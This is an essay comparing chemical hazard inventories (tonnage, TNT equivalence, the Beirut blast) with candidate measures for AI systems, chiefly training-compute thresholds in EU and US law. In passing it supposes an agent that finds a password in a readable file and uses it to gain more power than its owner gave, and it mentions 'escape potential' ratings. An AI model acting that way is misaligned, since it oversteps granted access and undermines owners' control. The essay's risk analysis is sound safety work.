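# Candidate measures of an AI system's hazard inventory

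## How a stored quantity limits the size of an accident

A hazard inventory, in its original sense, is the quantity of dangerous material that a site holds, such as the tonnes of chlorine in a tank or explosive in a magazine. Safety engineers count it because it limits how bad an accident at the site can be, and because they can count it before anything goes wrong. British, European and American regulators have all based rules on it. A plant takes on extra duties only if it holds more than a listed tonnage of a listed substance.

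It would help to know beforehand how large an accident an artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause. In a chemical plant, the tonnage of hazardous material stored limits the size of an accident. An AI system has no such tonnage, but several other quantities might serve the same purpose: the computing used to build the system, the number of copies running, what those copies have permission to access, the money they control and the machines they can reach. Whether any of them would work depends on exactly how tonnage limits an accident, so it is best to start with the industrial case.

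### Hazard, severity and inventory

*Nomenclature for Hazard and Risk Assessment in the Process Industries* (Jones, 1992) defines a hazard as a physical situation with the potential to hurt people or to damage property or the environment, and risk as the likelihood that a specified bad event will happen. An inventory bears only on severity, which is the amount of harm an accident does, and not on the accident's probability. For example, fifty tonnes of chlorine behind a rusty valve is the same inventory as fifty tonnes behind a new one, even though the rusty valve is more likely to leak.

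Leaving the chemistry aside, then, a hazard inventory is a stock, countable before an accident, that limits how much harm the accident can do.

Some safety methods define a hazard as a dangerous state of a system rather than a stored quantity. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is used in aviation and the car industry, traces accidents to the way the parts of a system control one another. Its handbook, as reported in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Two trains heading towards each other on a single track are a hazard in this sense. Their kinetic energy could be added up, but an STPA analyst would ask how the signals let them get there. The two definitions are largely compatible, since STPA is a way of finding out how accidents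 happen and an inventory limits their size however they happen. Still, the dangerous-state definition may suit AI better, and a failed search for an AI inventory would be some evidence that it does.

### From tonnes to metres

Explosions are where the idea works best. Substances differ in how much energy a kilogram releases, so engineers convert everything into the mass of TNT (trinitrotoluene) that would put the same energy into the blast:

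TNT equivalent = mass × energy per kilogram × fraction taking part ÷ energy per kilogram of TNT

The fraction is needed because much of a fuel cloud burns too slowly, or mixes too poorly with air, to add to the blast. EPA (1999), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance for chemical sites, sets the fraction at 10 per cent for a worst-case cloud of flammable vapour. It lists the energy released as 4,680 kilojoules per kilogram for TNT and 46,333 for propane. Propane's figure is higher because it burns with oxygen from the air, which isn't part of the stored weight. Ten tonnes of propane are therefore equivalent to 10,000 × 46,333 × 0.1 ÷ 4,680, or about 9,900 kilograms of TNT.

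A second formula turns that mass into a distance. For the radius at which the blast still adds one pound per square inch to normal air pressure, the threshold that American regulators use, it is:

radius in metres = 17 × cube root of the TNT equivalent in kilograms

Ten tonnes of propane give 365 metres. Eighty tonnes give 730.

The distance a blast reaches at a given strength grows with the cube root of the explosive mass, because the energy spreads through a volume, which grows with the cube of its radius. Reaching twice as far therefore takes eight times the mass. The area of ground affected grows with the square of the radius, so eight times the mass quadruples it.

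Because of the same geometry, cutting the stock shrinks the area at risk by a smaller proportion. In a worked example from the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Guidance on Hazard Assessment for Reactive Hazard Substances (RHSs) and RHS Mixtures* (2004), a tank holding 100,000 pounds of an unstable peroxide has a blast radius of 0.49 miles. Halving the amount reduces the radius to 0.39 miles, which leaves about four fifths of the original distance and five eighths of the area.

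The propane figure is also not a firm limit, because the 10 per cent is a convention and a cloud that mixed unusually well could exceed it. If all ten tonnes took part, the radius would be 786 metres instead of 365. New Jersey's rules set the fraction at 100 per cent for unstable substances inside a vessel, and a real upper limit requires the same assumption.

### Beirut, August 2020

On 4 August 2020 a fire in a warehouse in the port of Beirut set off a store of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient. The official figure for the store was about 2,750 tonnes. Ammonium nitrate has roughly half the explosive effect of TNT, so *Yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion* (Pilger, Gaebler and colleagues, 2021) calculates that the store should have yielded about 1.4 kilotons, the energy of 1,400 tonnes of TNT.

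Several groups measured the blast without relying on that figure. In *Preliminary yield estimation of the 2020 Beirut explosion using video footage*, Rigby, Lodge and colleagues (2020) used 16 social media videos to work out when the blast wave reached 38 points at known distances. They compared these times with curves from old experiments on TNT charges. The curves use scaled distance, which is distance divided by the cube root of the charge's mass, so one curve applies to charges of every size. The estimated yield is the mass that best fits the curve. The largest test charge was 400 tonnes, so the Beirut estimate relies on the cube-root law to extrapolate slightly beyond the experiments. The group's best estimate was 0.50 kilotons, with a reasonable upper limit of 1.12. They had earlier estimated 1.0 to 1.5 kilotons, but revised this after finding that some of the videos had lost frames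 during upload to or download from social media.

Pilger and colleagues estimated the yield at 0.13 to 2 kilotons, using seismometers, satellite radar images of the damage and the network of very-low-frequency microphones built to detect nuclear tests. That range is too wide to be much of a check. Goldstein, in *Beirut Explosion Yield and Mushroom Cloud Height*, got about 1.4 kilotons from the size of the crater. *Beirut explosion* analysed the fireball's first 170 milliseconds and got a much lower figure of 0.2 kilotons, give or take 0.08.

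These estimates differ widely, but none exceeds 2.75 kilotons, the yield if the ammonium nitrate had been as powerful as TNT. Goldstein took that figure from the reported stock and used it as the upper bound. The top of Pilger and colleagues' range is above the tighter limit of 1.4 kilotons, but it comes from damage more than a kilometre from the port. Closer in, where they trust the method more, the same radar data give a yield of at most 1.1 kilotons.

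The limit holds because an explosion cannot release more energy than the material stores. One accident that stays under the limit proves little, but the Beirut explosion illustrates how far below it an accident can fall. On Rigby and colleagues' best estimate, the blast was a little over a third of the maximum for the tonnage stored.

An incorrect tonnage may explain part of the gap. L'Orient Today's *FBI probe shows amount of chemicals in Beirut blast was a fraction* (2021) reports the FBI's estimate that only about 552 of the 2,754 tonnes that arrived by ship in 2013 exploded. A senior Lebanese official suggested that either thieves had taken some of it, or only part detonated and the blast threw the rest into the sea (Israel Hayom, 2021). At half the power of TNT, 552 tonnes would yield about 0.28 kilotons. That agrees with the fireball estimate but is well below the one from the videos,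 so the yields don't settle how much was there. The recorded tonnage at least erred on the safe side. If a warehouse held five times more than its records showed, an explosion could be far larger than the records suggested.

### What tonnage leaves open

The tonnage of a store limits the energy an accident can release, but the number of deaths also depends on how many people are nearby. The Beirut explosion killed more than 200 people because the port is next to a city, and BBC News' *Beirut blast was 'historically' powerful* mentions damage to windows 10 kilometres away. The same inventory in a desert would have killed almost nobody. Jones makes the same point by comparing ten tonnes of a toxic substance with one tonne. The larger quantity can do harm further away, but it injures nobody if nobody is in range, and if people are in range, wind and weather affect how many it reaches.

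V. C. Marshall, a British safety specialist, tried to quantify this with a "mortality index". The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Mortality Index* defines it as the average ratio of casualties to the mass of material or energy released, based on the historical record. Marshall's *Quantification as a Means of Control of Toxic Hazards* (1982) cites about 0.33 deaths per tonne for industrial chlorine spills. At Ypres in April 1915, 166 tonnes of chlorine killed about 5,000 soldiers in a surprise attack, or 30 per tonne, which is about ninety times the industrial figure.

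Marshall also calculated that one tonne of chlorine could in theory kill 3.5 million people if each of them received a dose. He thought such figures largely meaningless. Even at Ypres, the attackers released around 100,000 fatal doses for every man who died. The theoretical figure leaves out the vector, Marshall's word for whatever carries the poison to people. A gas under pressure spreads by itself when released, whereas a solid mostly stays where it is. When a column burst at an ammonia plant in Manfredonia, Italy, in 1976, it spread about ten tonnes of arsenic oxides over ten square kilometres, but no one died. The European rules then in draft set the threshold for arsenic compounds at a few hundred kilograms, compared with 50 tonnes for chlorine, and Marshall thought the arsenic figure made no sense.

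The size of an accident can be measured by more than deaths. In 1976, a runaway reaction at Seveso, Italy, released two or three kilograms of dioxin. The disaster forced 733 people out of their homes and cost about £70 million, but it killed no one, so a mortality index would score it at zero.

Explosions need no vector, but their deaths per tonne still vary with the mass stored. If people live evenly spread around a store, eight times the mass doubles the blast radius and quadruples the area inside it, so about four times as many people die and the deaths per tonne halve. Najjar (2007), in *Using historic accident data to estimate the potential fatalities*, collected records of fires, explosions and toxic releases worldwide and looked for formulas that would predict deaths from mass. Some relationships emerged, but more accurate predictions required other factors.

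A limit can be true but useless, as "at most 3.5 million deaths per tonne" is. The 786-metre radius for ten tonnes of propane is much more useful because someone can count the people who live within it.

### The four tests

Tonnage is useful as a limit because it has four properties, and a measure for AI needs all four to serve the same purpose.

The quantity of hazardous material stored at a site sets an upper limit on the severity of an accident there, whatever the cause. Strictly, the tonnage limits the energy released, and calculating a limit on the harm also requires counting what lies in range. The limit is useful mainly because it applies to any cause, so an engineer who knows the tonnage doesn't have to have thought of the welding spark, the arsonist or the lightning.

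A stored quantity limits the size of an accident only if it cannot grow while the accident is under way. Ammonium nitrate meets this condition because it does not make more of itself. An infection does not, because it can spread after health officials count the infected passengers on a plane, and a month later that count no longer limits the number of cases. Even with chemicals, a fire can spread to the next tank and involve more material than was recorded for the first. For American rules, EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* defines the worst case as a single failure, measured by the largest quantity that one vessel or process line could release. This definition depends on a judgement about which stocks could be released together, and that judgement could be wrong.

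Someone has to be able to count the stock in advance. Under New Jersey's guidance, if a tank can hold 100,000 pounds and the operator has a rule never to fill it past 50,000, the worst case must still assume 100,000, because the rule might fail. Deciding how much is too much was harder than counting. A British government circular of 1972 listed 25 tons for chlorine and 250 for ammonia, figures that rested on admittedly somewhat arbitrary assumptions. Marshall later judged the figures for the common gases about right. On the industrial average, a spill of 50 tonnes of chlorine, the draft European threshold, would kill about 15 people.

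Lastly, the owner can choose to reduce the stored quantity. This was the main theme of Trevor Kletz, a safety engineer at the British chemical company ICI. In 1974 an explosion wrecked a chemical plant at Flixborough in England. NSPE's *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer* describes the plant's inventory of hot, flammable liquid as very large. Kletz responded with a lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", which CEP (2012), a chemical engineers' magazine, dates to 1977 and AIChE to 1978. He argued that engineers should remove hazards where they can before relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them. Najjar repeats his example of stairs, where most accidents in the home happen. One can fit handrails and child gates, or avoid stairs by living in a bungalow. The Chemical Engineer's *Words from the Wise* (2022) also lists a saying by Kletz about people who are not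 there, which applies the same idea to the number of people within range of an accident.

### Ceiling, proxy and multiplier

Many numbers go up as accidents get worse, and most of them are not ceilings.

A stored quantity limits the size of an accident only if nothing adds to it during the accident, which is why the fixed-stock test matters. A full bath with the taps off can leak no more water through the floor than it holds, but if the taps are running, the leak can exceed that amount.

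A dog's weight is a proxy, meaning a quantity that tends to rise with severity but does not limit it. Heavy dogs generally do more damage when they bite, so weight is useful to a landlord who knows nothing else about a dog. But a small dog can still seriously hurt a child. Proxies are therefore good for deciding where to look first, but they can't support a promise that harm will stay below a given level.

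Suppose a pharmacy prints the wrong dose on a label. The number of bottles with that label multiplies the harm from one bottle. But that number puts an upper limit on the total harm only if someone can also put an upper limit on the harm from a single bottle.

Splitting a stock among several tanks is a sensible precaution, but multipliers can make it backfire. If the eighty tonnes of propane from the earlier example are divided equally among eight tanks, far enough apart that none can set off another, an accident at one tank covers a quarter of the area that an accident at the single large tank would have covered. But if all eight tanks have the same faulty valve and the valves all fail on the same day, the eight accidents together cover twice the area of the large one.

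### The AI terms

Applying these tests to the candidate measures for AI requires a few terms. A model is a large file of numbers, together with the program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets those numbers by running the model on large amounts of data and adjusting it a little at a time. An instance is one running copy of a model, working on its own task. An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps instead of only answering. Access privileges are what a system may read, change, run or approve.

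Unlike fuel, a model's weights have no heat of combustion from which to calculate a limit on the size of an accident. Much of the harm an agent could do depends on the accounts, records and machines it can access.

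## What an AI system stores and what it can release

Explosives do harm by releasing energy, and one school of safety research explains almost every injury the same way. That view suggests measuring an AI system's hazard inventory by the energy it holds. A computer holds very little. A typical laptop battery stores about 60 watt-hours, or 216 kilojoules, which by EPA's figure is the energy in 46 grams of TNT. A data centre draws far more power than a laptop, but it turns the electricity into heat as it arrives and stores hardly any energy apart from its backup batteries and diesel fuel. If an AI system causes a large accident, most of the energy has to come from something the computer connects to.

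### Injury as a transfer of energy

James Gibson, an experimental psychologist at Cornell University, argued in 1961 that only an exchange of energy can injure a living thing. The energy might be mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical, and Gibson thought these five forms covered every source of injury. William Haddon, an American physician, reached much the same conclusion three months later without having read Gibson's paper.

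In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon explained the idea by comparing injury with infection. He treated energy as the counterpart of the germ, because every injury from a fall requires mechanical energy, just as every case of malaria requires the parasite. Objects such as hot rivets and power lines are "vehicles" that carry the energy to people. Haddon disagreed with an earlier writer who had likened a loose board in a home accident to the germ, since people often fall without a loose board.

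The damage energy does depends on how fast it arrives as well as how much arrives. Haddon (1973), in *Energy damage and the Ten Countermeasures Strategies*, described a class of events in which energy reaches people or objects in amounts and at rates that damage them. A rocket launch gives astronauts an enormous amount of mechanical energy without hurting them, because the forces stay below what a healthy body can withstand.

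Haddon also listed ten strategies for reducing damage. The first three in his 1980 version are to avoid creating the hazard, to create less of it, and to prevent the release of what already exists. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, read the first as a challenge to ask whether a dangerous product, such as certain types of handgun, has to exist. Kletz gave chemical companies similar advice. Engineers have since built a method on the energy view. *Energy Trace and Barrier Analysis* describes how the analyst looks for an unwanted flow of energy, for barriers too weak to stop it, and for people or objects in its path.

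Some injuries don't fit the energy view well. Drowning and carbon monoxide poisoning kill by interfering with the body's use of energy, and frostbite comes from a lack of heat. A system that controls heating or an air supply can therefore kill people by switching it off, without releasing any energy. Stolen money, leaked records and false rumours don't fit the energy view at all. Haddon later extended his ten strategies to hazards of every kind, including oil spills and governments that wage war, but there is no way to total those hazards in joules.

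### Triggers and stores

In his essay *Determinism and Free Will* (1873), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell gave examples of tiny causes with enormous results: a spark that sets fire to a forest, a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside and a word that starts a war.

A trigger releases harm stored elsewhere and holds little of its own. The spark is a trigger, and the forest is the store. In Beirut, the warehouse fire was the trigger and the ammonium nitrate was the store.

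*Hazard as a concept* (2019), a chapter in the OHS Body of Knowledge, an Australian reference work for safety professionals, offers a test that helps distinguish a hazard from its trigger: something is a hazard if eliminating it would leave no risk. Eliminating the forest would make a forest fire impossible, but eliminating a spark would not, because lightning or a campfire could still start one.

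The size of a trigger is almost no guide to the size of the accident, since a match and a blowtorch can burn down the same forest. If an AI system is purely a trigger, no measurement of the model or its computers can set an upper bound on the harm. The inventory would have to be measured from the stores that the system can release.

NASA's guide to software safety treats ordinary software as unable to injure anyone by itself, but hazardous through what it controls and the information it supplies. If an operator has to shut down a machine when it gets too hot, NASA classes all the software between the temperature sensor and the operator's screen as safety-critical, although none of it can move anything. Software that prevents accidents also counts, such as a program that closes a valve when the pressure rises. Such a program can cause an explosion by failing to act.

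Another difference between a match and an agent is that a match can only set fire to what it touches, whereas an agent with many tools may have access to several stores, and its actions determine which ones it releases. Calling an AI system a trigger therefore doesn't specify which stores to count.

### Energy levels for AI

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) is an early attempt to rate AI systems by energy. It assigns a low, medium or high energy class to each of a system's "targets", meaning anything its output can affect. It then combines this class with the "knowledge gap", which is how far the use of a technology has outpaced people's understanding of it. The combination gives a grade of damage and the most distant group of people who might suffer it.

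| Energy level | Examples | Small or medium knowledge gap | Large knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Computers, household appliances, battery-operated devices | Low damage, up to users and other staff | Medium damage, up to future generations |
| Medium | Transport, small factories, mining | Medium damage, up to bystanders | High damage, up to future generations |
| High | Nuclear power, space travel, some chemical plants | High damage, up to bystanders | Catastrophic damage, up to future generations |

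Computers are in the lowest class, along with household appliances. An AI system gets a higher rating only because of what it controls, which is reasonable if the system is a trigger.

Even so, two of the paper's case studies suggest that energy is a poor guide to harm. One is HAL 9000, the fictional computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Williams and Yampolskiy rate the ship's life support as low energy, but they estimate that misusing it could cost four lives and $10 billion. They give the same estimate for navigation, which they rate as medium energy. Life support is an awkward case for the energy view because a crew can die from lack of air without any large release of energy.

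The other is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 and users manipulated into producing hate speech. Its energy level is low and its knowledge gap is medium, so its damage rating in the table is low. Yet its damage potential is listed as high in the same case study's recommendations. Energy level is at best a proxy, and it may not work even as a proxy when software deals mainly in words.

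### The maximum damage for each target

The framework includes a second figure that comes much closer to an upper limit. For each target, the analyst estimates the most damage, in money and lives, that anyone could do with it. Williams and Yampolskiy suggest imagining that a human adversary has taken control of the AI component and is trying to cause as much harm as possible. They chose a human because they thought the true worst case would be absurdly unlikely or require a superhuman AI. This makes the exercise manageable, but the estimate will be too low for any system that can find ways of doing harm that a person would miss.

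Most accidents should fall well below the maximum, as the Beirut explosion did. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found some malicious intent in only eight.

They also report a case in which the harm exceeded their estimated maximum. For a robot vacuum cleaner in a home, they put the maximum at about $200, assuming that an adversary could knock over some furniture or drive the robot downstairs or into water. They then learned that a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and that paramedics had to free her. The harm was minor, and no adversary was involved. A maximum estimated by listing possible accidents can be too low if the list leaves one out, whereas a tonnage doesn't depend on such a list.

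Their example of a nuclear power station, where an AI component controls the cooling, shows how much the answer can vary even when everyone has thought of the same accident. One analyst might say the worst outcome is a lost day of production, because the backup cooling would prevent permanent damage. Another might assume that the backup fails too, which could destroy the reactor core, but trust the containment building to protect everyone outside. A third might assume that the containment also fails, in which case a meltdown could harm millions of people.

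All three analysts are describing the same component in the same plant, but they disagree about which barriers will hold. That disagreement is more about the probability of an accident than about what the plant stores. Giving no credit to any barrier, much as New Jersey gives none to an operator's rule about half-filling a tank, would settle it and produce the largest of the three answers. But that answer would depend on the radioactive material in the core and the number of people nearby, and it would stay the same if the plant replaced the AI with a thermostat.

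Williams and Yampolskiy accept that the maximum is very hard to predict before an accident, and they include it as a rough estimate. It has the right form for an upper limit, but nobody can yet measure it the way an inspector measures tonnes of hazardous material.

### The power that people hand over

The framework rests on Williams and Yampolskiy's premise that, with the technology of the time, AI systems can do harm only with the power that people put directly in their control. If this is true, an AI inventory would be fairly simple, because an owner could list everything handed over and work out a maximum for each item.

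The robot vacuum cleaner is consistent with this premise, even though the estimate was wrong. It used only the wheels, brush and suction that its owner had given it.

The word "directly" is more of a problem. A temperature display doesn't control a machine, but a false reading can lead the operator, who does control it, to keep it running until it fails. Williams and Yampolskiy recognise that many AI systems act by informing people. In the HAL case study, they treat conversation with the crew as a separate target and put the maximum damage at $5 billion, mostly because a crew that no longer trusted the computer would probably fail its mission. That damage goes beyond the power anyone put directly in HAL's control.

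The premise also requires the power handed over to stay the same. Williams and Yampolskiy limit the premise to existing AI, and they rate "escape potential" separately, on a scale from zero to three. In 2021 they judged that AI systems either did not try to escape their confinement or could not do so in a way that put people at risk. An agent that finds a password in a file it may read, and then uses it, finishes its task with more power than its owner gave it. Because its power can grow in this way, it fails the fixed-stock test.

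The premise therefore holds for a robot vacuum cleaner. But if an agent can send email and run its own programs, a list of what its owner gave it is only a minimum estimate of its hazard inventory.

### Where the system ends

Anyone taking an inventory has to decide where its boundary lies, such as which tanks belong to a site. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an AI system in a chemical plant whose output could be the signal inside the computer, the current leaving the controller, the movement of a valve, the flow of fluid through it or the reaction downstream. Any of these can be analysed as the output, and each has different consequences. They offer no rule for choosing between them and recommend repeating the analysis with the boundary in different places. *Engineering a Safer World*, a textbook on system safety, also covers drawing the boundaries before it covers identifying the hazards.

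If the boundary includes only the system's own resources, the inventory is a computer and perhaps a battery, and the figure is far too low. A boundary around everything the system could conceivably reach could take in the whole economy, because an agent with internet access might reach other companies' computers, and through them banks, power stations and the people who run them. The resulting figure might be a true upper limit, but it would be as useless as Marshall's 3.5 million deaths per tonne of chlorine. It would also be the same for a chatbot that answers questions about train times as for a system that runs a refinery, if both were online.

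The problem is easier for chemical engineers, who can draw a circle around a tank and ignore what lies outside it. Distance doesn't limit an AI system in the same way, because a command sent over a network is just as effective a thousand kilometres away.

A rule in NASA's guide could serve as a compromise. Without adequate partitioning, a program that runs on the same computer as safety-critical software also counts as safety-critical, because it could freeze the computer or overwrite the other software's memory. A similar rule for AI would count every store that the system's actions could release, unless a barrier prevents the release.

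The disagreement about the nuclear plant applies here too, because the total depends on which barriers deserve credit. Software cannot open a valve that has no motor, so that barrier is easier to trust than an instruction to leave a motorised valve alone, which might fail.

### The warehouse system

An invented example makes the candidate measures easier to compare. A company that distributes farm supplies uses an AI system to run a warehouse. The developer trained the system's model on 40 trillion tokens, which are words and fragments of words. The model has 200 billion active parameters, the numbers it uses to process each token. Fifty instances of the model run at the same time.

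The system can place orders of up to $20,000 each, with no daily limit. It directs 12 automated forklifts and controls the ventilation in a store that holds 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate.

The ammonium nitrate was dangerous before the company installed the AI system, and an explosion could be just as large if a simple timer ran the fans. The system's hazard inventory would include the ammonium nitrate if its boundary enclosed everything the system controls, but not if it enclosed only the computers. The stock might also grow beyond 800 tonnes, because the system could order more.

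## Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may include fractions. Regulators already set thresholds for training compute, much as they do for tonnage. In the European Union and some American states, a developer takes on extra duties if training its model took more than a listed number of FLOP.

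### Two ways to count

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it trained on can estimate the total:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer multiplies each active parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Many models consist of several smaller networks, only some of which run for a given token, so the count excludes parameters that are idle for that token.

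For the warehouse system's model, this gives 6 × 200 billion × 40 trillion, or 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula ignores some computation, such as comparing each token with the ones before it, but the error is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed calculation 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent.

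The other method needs no knowledge of the model, only of the machines that trained it:

training compute = number of chips × hours × peak speed per hour × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is usually between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3.6 × 10^18 per hour. At 40 per cent utilisation, 20,000 of them would train the warehouse system's model in about 1,670 hours, or 69 days.

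Across 23 models with enough public information to use both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the figure for the warehouse system were wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true value would still lie between 2.4 × 10^25 and 9.6 × 10^25. An error that large would be too much for an inspection of chemical tanks, but it is tolerable here because legal thresholds for AI are a factor of ten apart.

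### What belongs in the count

Which operations to include is more disputed. In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. Later stages, together called post-training, teach it to follow instructions or reason through problems.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend counting only the compute used in pre-training. They found that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually added about 1 per cent to the total. Apart from a small robotics model, the largest increase they knew of was 14 per cent. Other companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and would have to redo the count each time if it included fine-tuning.

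The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the training compute for its R1 model on post-training. In a 2025 article with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, the research group Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it would soon have exceeded the compute for pre-training.

Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, is harder to account for. The introductory text of the EU's AI Act lists generating this data among the activities to count. Erben and colleagues would leave it out, because developers can reuse the text for other models and an auditor can't easily tell which model wrote it. For Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI considers a relatively extreme case, generating the data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training.

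Distillation causes the largest discrepancies. A developer trains a small "student" model to match the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student ends up better than its own training compute would suggest. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Erben and colleagues would count the operations the teacher performs to produce outputs for the student, but not those used to train the teacher.

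The warehouse system shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose that post-training made up 20 per cent of the model's own training and its developer used synthetic data on the scale of phi-4. Suppose too that a teacher with a trillion active parameters processed all 40 trillion tokens, using two operations per parameter per token, and had itself been trained on the same number of tokens.

| Added to the count | Running total in FLOP |
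|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Post-training | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic data | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| The teacher's outputs | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| The teacher's own training | 3.9 × 10^26 |

The last total is eight times the first, for the same model. This problem doesn't arise with stored fertiliser, because the tonnage of ammonium nitrate in a store doesn't depend on how the factory made it.

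### The case for compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler make the best-known argument for basing regulation on training compute. They claim that compute tracks what a model can do. Researchers have found "scaling laws", by which a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls predictably as training compute increases. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. More capable models could do more harm if someone misused them or if they pursued goals their developers did not intend. People would also use them more widely and rely on them more, so a failure would matter more.

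That chain has three links, from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk. Heim and Koessler accept that none of them is perfect. The weaknesses compound, so if each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

Erben and colleagues also assume that developers know a model's training compute early. A large training run takes thousands of chips and millions of dollars, so a developer has to plan it in detail. They think a developer can usually be confident, one to three weeks before the main run begins, that the run will cross a compute threshold. Developers can't test what the model can do until it exists.

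Outsiders can also check the figure, in principle. Cloud companies that rent out chips keep usage records for billing, and a regulator could compare those records with a developer's declaration without learning how the model works. In practice, a developer could split the work between several cloud companies or use its own data centre. Erben and colleagues add that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where a European regulator has little power to demand records.

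Heim and Koessler also argue that the measure is hard to cheat, because a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. And since compute costs money, a high threshold spares small companies. They estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and 10^26 FLOP about $70 million.

They conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and that tests of each model's capabilities should then determine which precautions it needs. They call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and think most rules on AI shouldn't depend on it. A proxy is good enough for a first filter, so their case can succeed even if training compute fails as a measure of hazard inventory.

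### Thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. Its enforcement powers over such models took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

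American thresholds are ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it is no longer in force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold and counts later fine-tuning toward it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26 and takes effect in January 2027.

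By the simple formula, the warehouse system's model is above the European threshold and below the American one. Under either threshold, the duties would fall on the model's developer. The company that connected the model to 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate would have none, even if it doubled the stock.

### Capability without more compute

Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and capability is becoming less predictable, and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. She also objected that regulators had no clear scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26, and that a fixed number would soon be out of date.

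Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds, which serve as a first filter and so can tolerate some errors. Erben and colleagues concede more, agreeing that the numbers lack a clear justification. They answer the point about small models by noting that the Commission can designate those separately, which accepts that a model under the threshold can be as dangerous as one above it. Their study isn't an independent defence, because Heim co-wrote it.

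Arbitrary numbers do not by themselves rule out a measure. Marshall could check the British tonnages of 1972 against deaths per tonne in real accidents, but there are no figures for deaths per FLOP.

Some of the best evidence for Hooker's main point comes from reasoning training, which rewards a model for solving problems step by step. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50 to 95 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Some of the improvement in scores came from letting the model work for longer on each answer.

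DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed a similar result, and its training is better documented. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent during reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

Capability can also rise after training. A coding agent can do things that the bare model can't, because its developer has given it a way to run programs and read files. Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to run a model from their thresholds, reasoning that it belongs to whoever deploys the model. That is a sensible way to divide legal duties, but it is less helpful for estimating how bad an accident could be, because the accident would involve the deployed system and all its tools.

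Epoch AI still considers compute useful for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, because it expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models that cost the most to train. But it warns that the compute regulators count may account for a shrinking share of a model's capability.

### How fast a fixed threshold drifts

Unlike a tonne of chlorine, which is as poisonous today as it was in 1915, a FLOP of training compute yields more capability each year because developers find better training methods and better data.

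Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. Answering GPQA Diamond questions with 75 per cent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

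Other estimates are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index of AI companies' advertised prices, adjusted for model quality, and found that it roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use many more tokens. The estimates differ partly because they define the product differently.

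These are all prices for running a model, but a legal threshold is based on the number of operations used to train it. One can change without the other. If a developer halves a model's parameters and doubles its training tokens, the formula gives the same training compute, but each token the model later produces takes half as many operations. If the smaller model performs as well, the price of that performance also halves.

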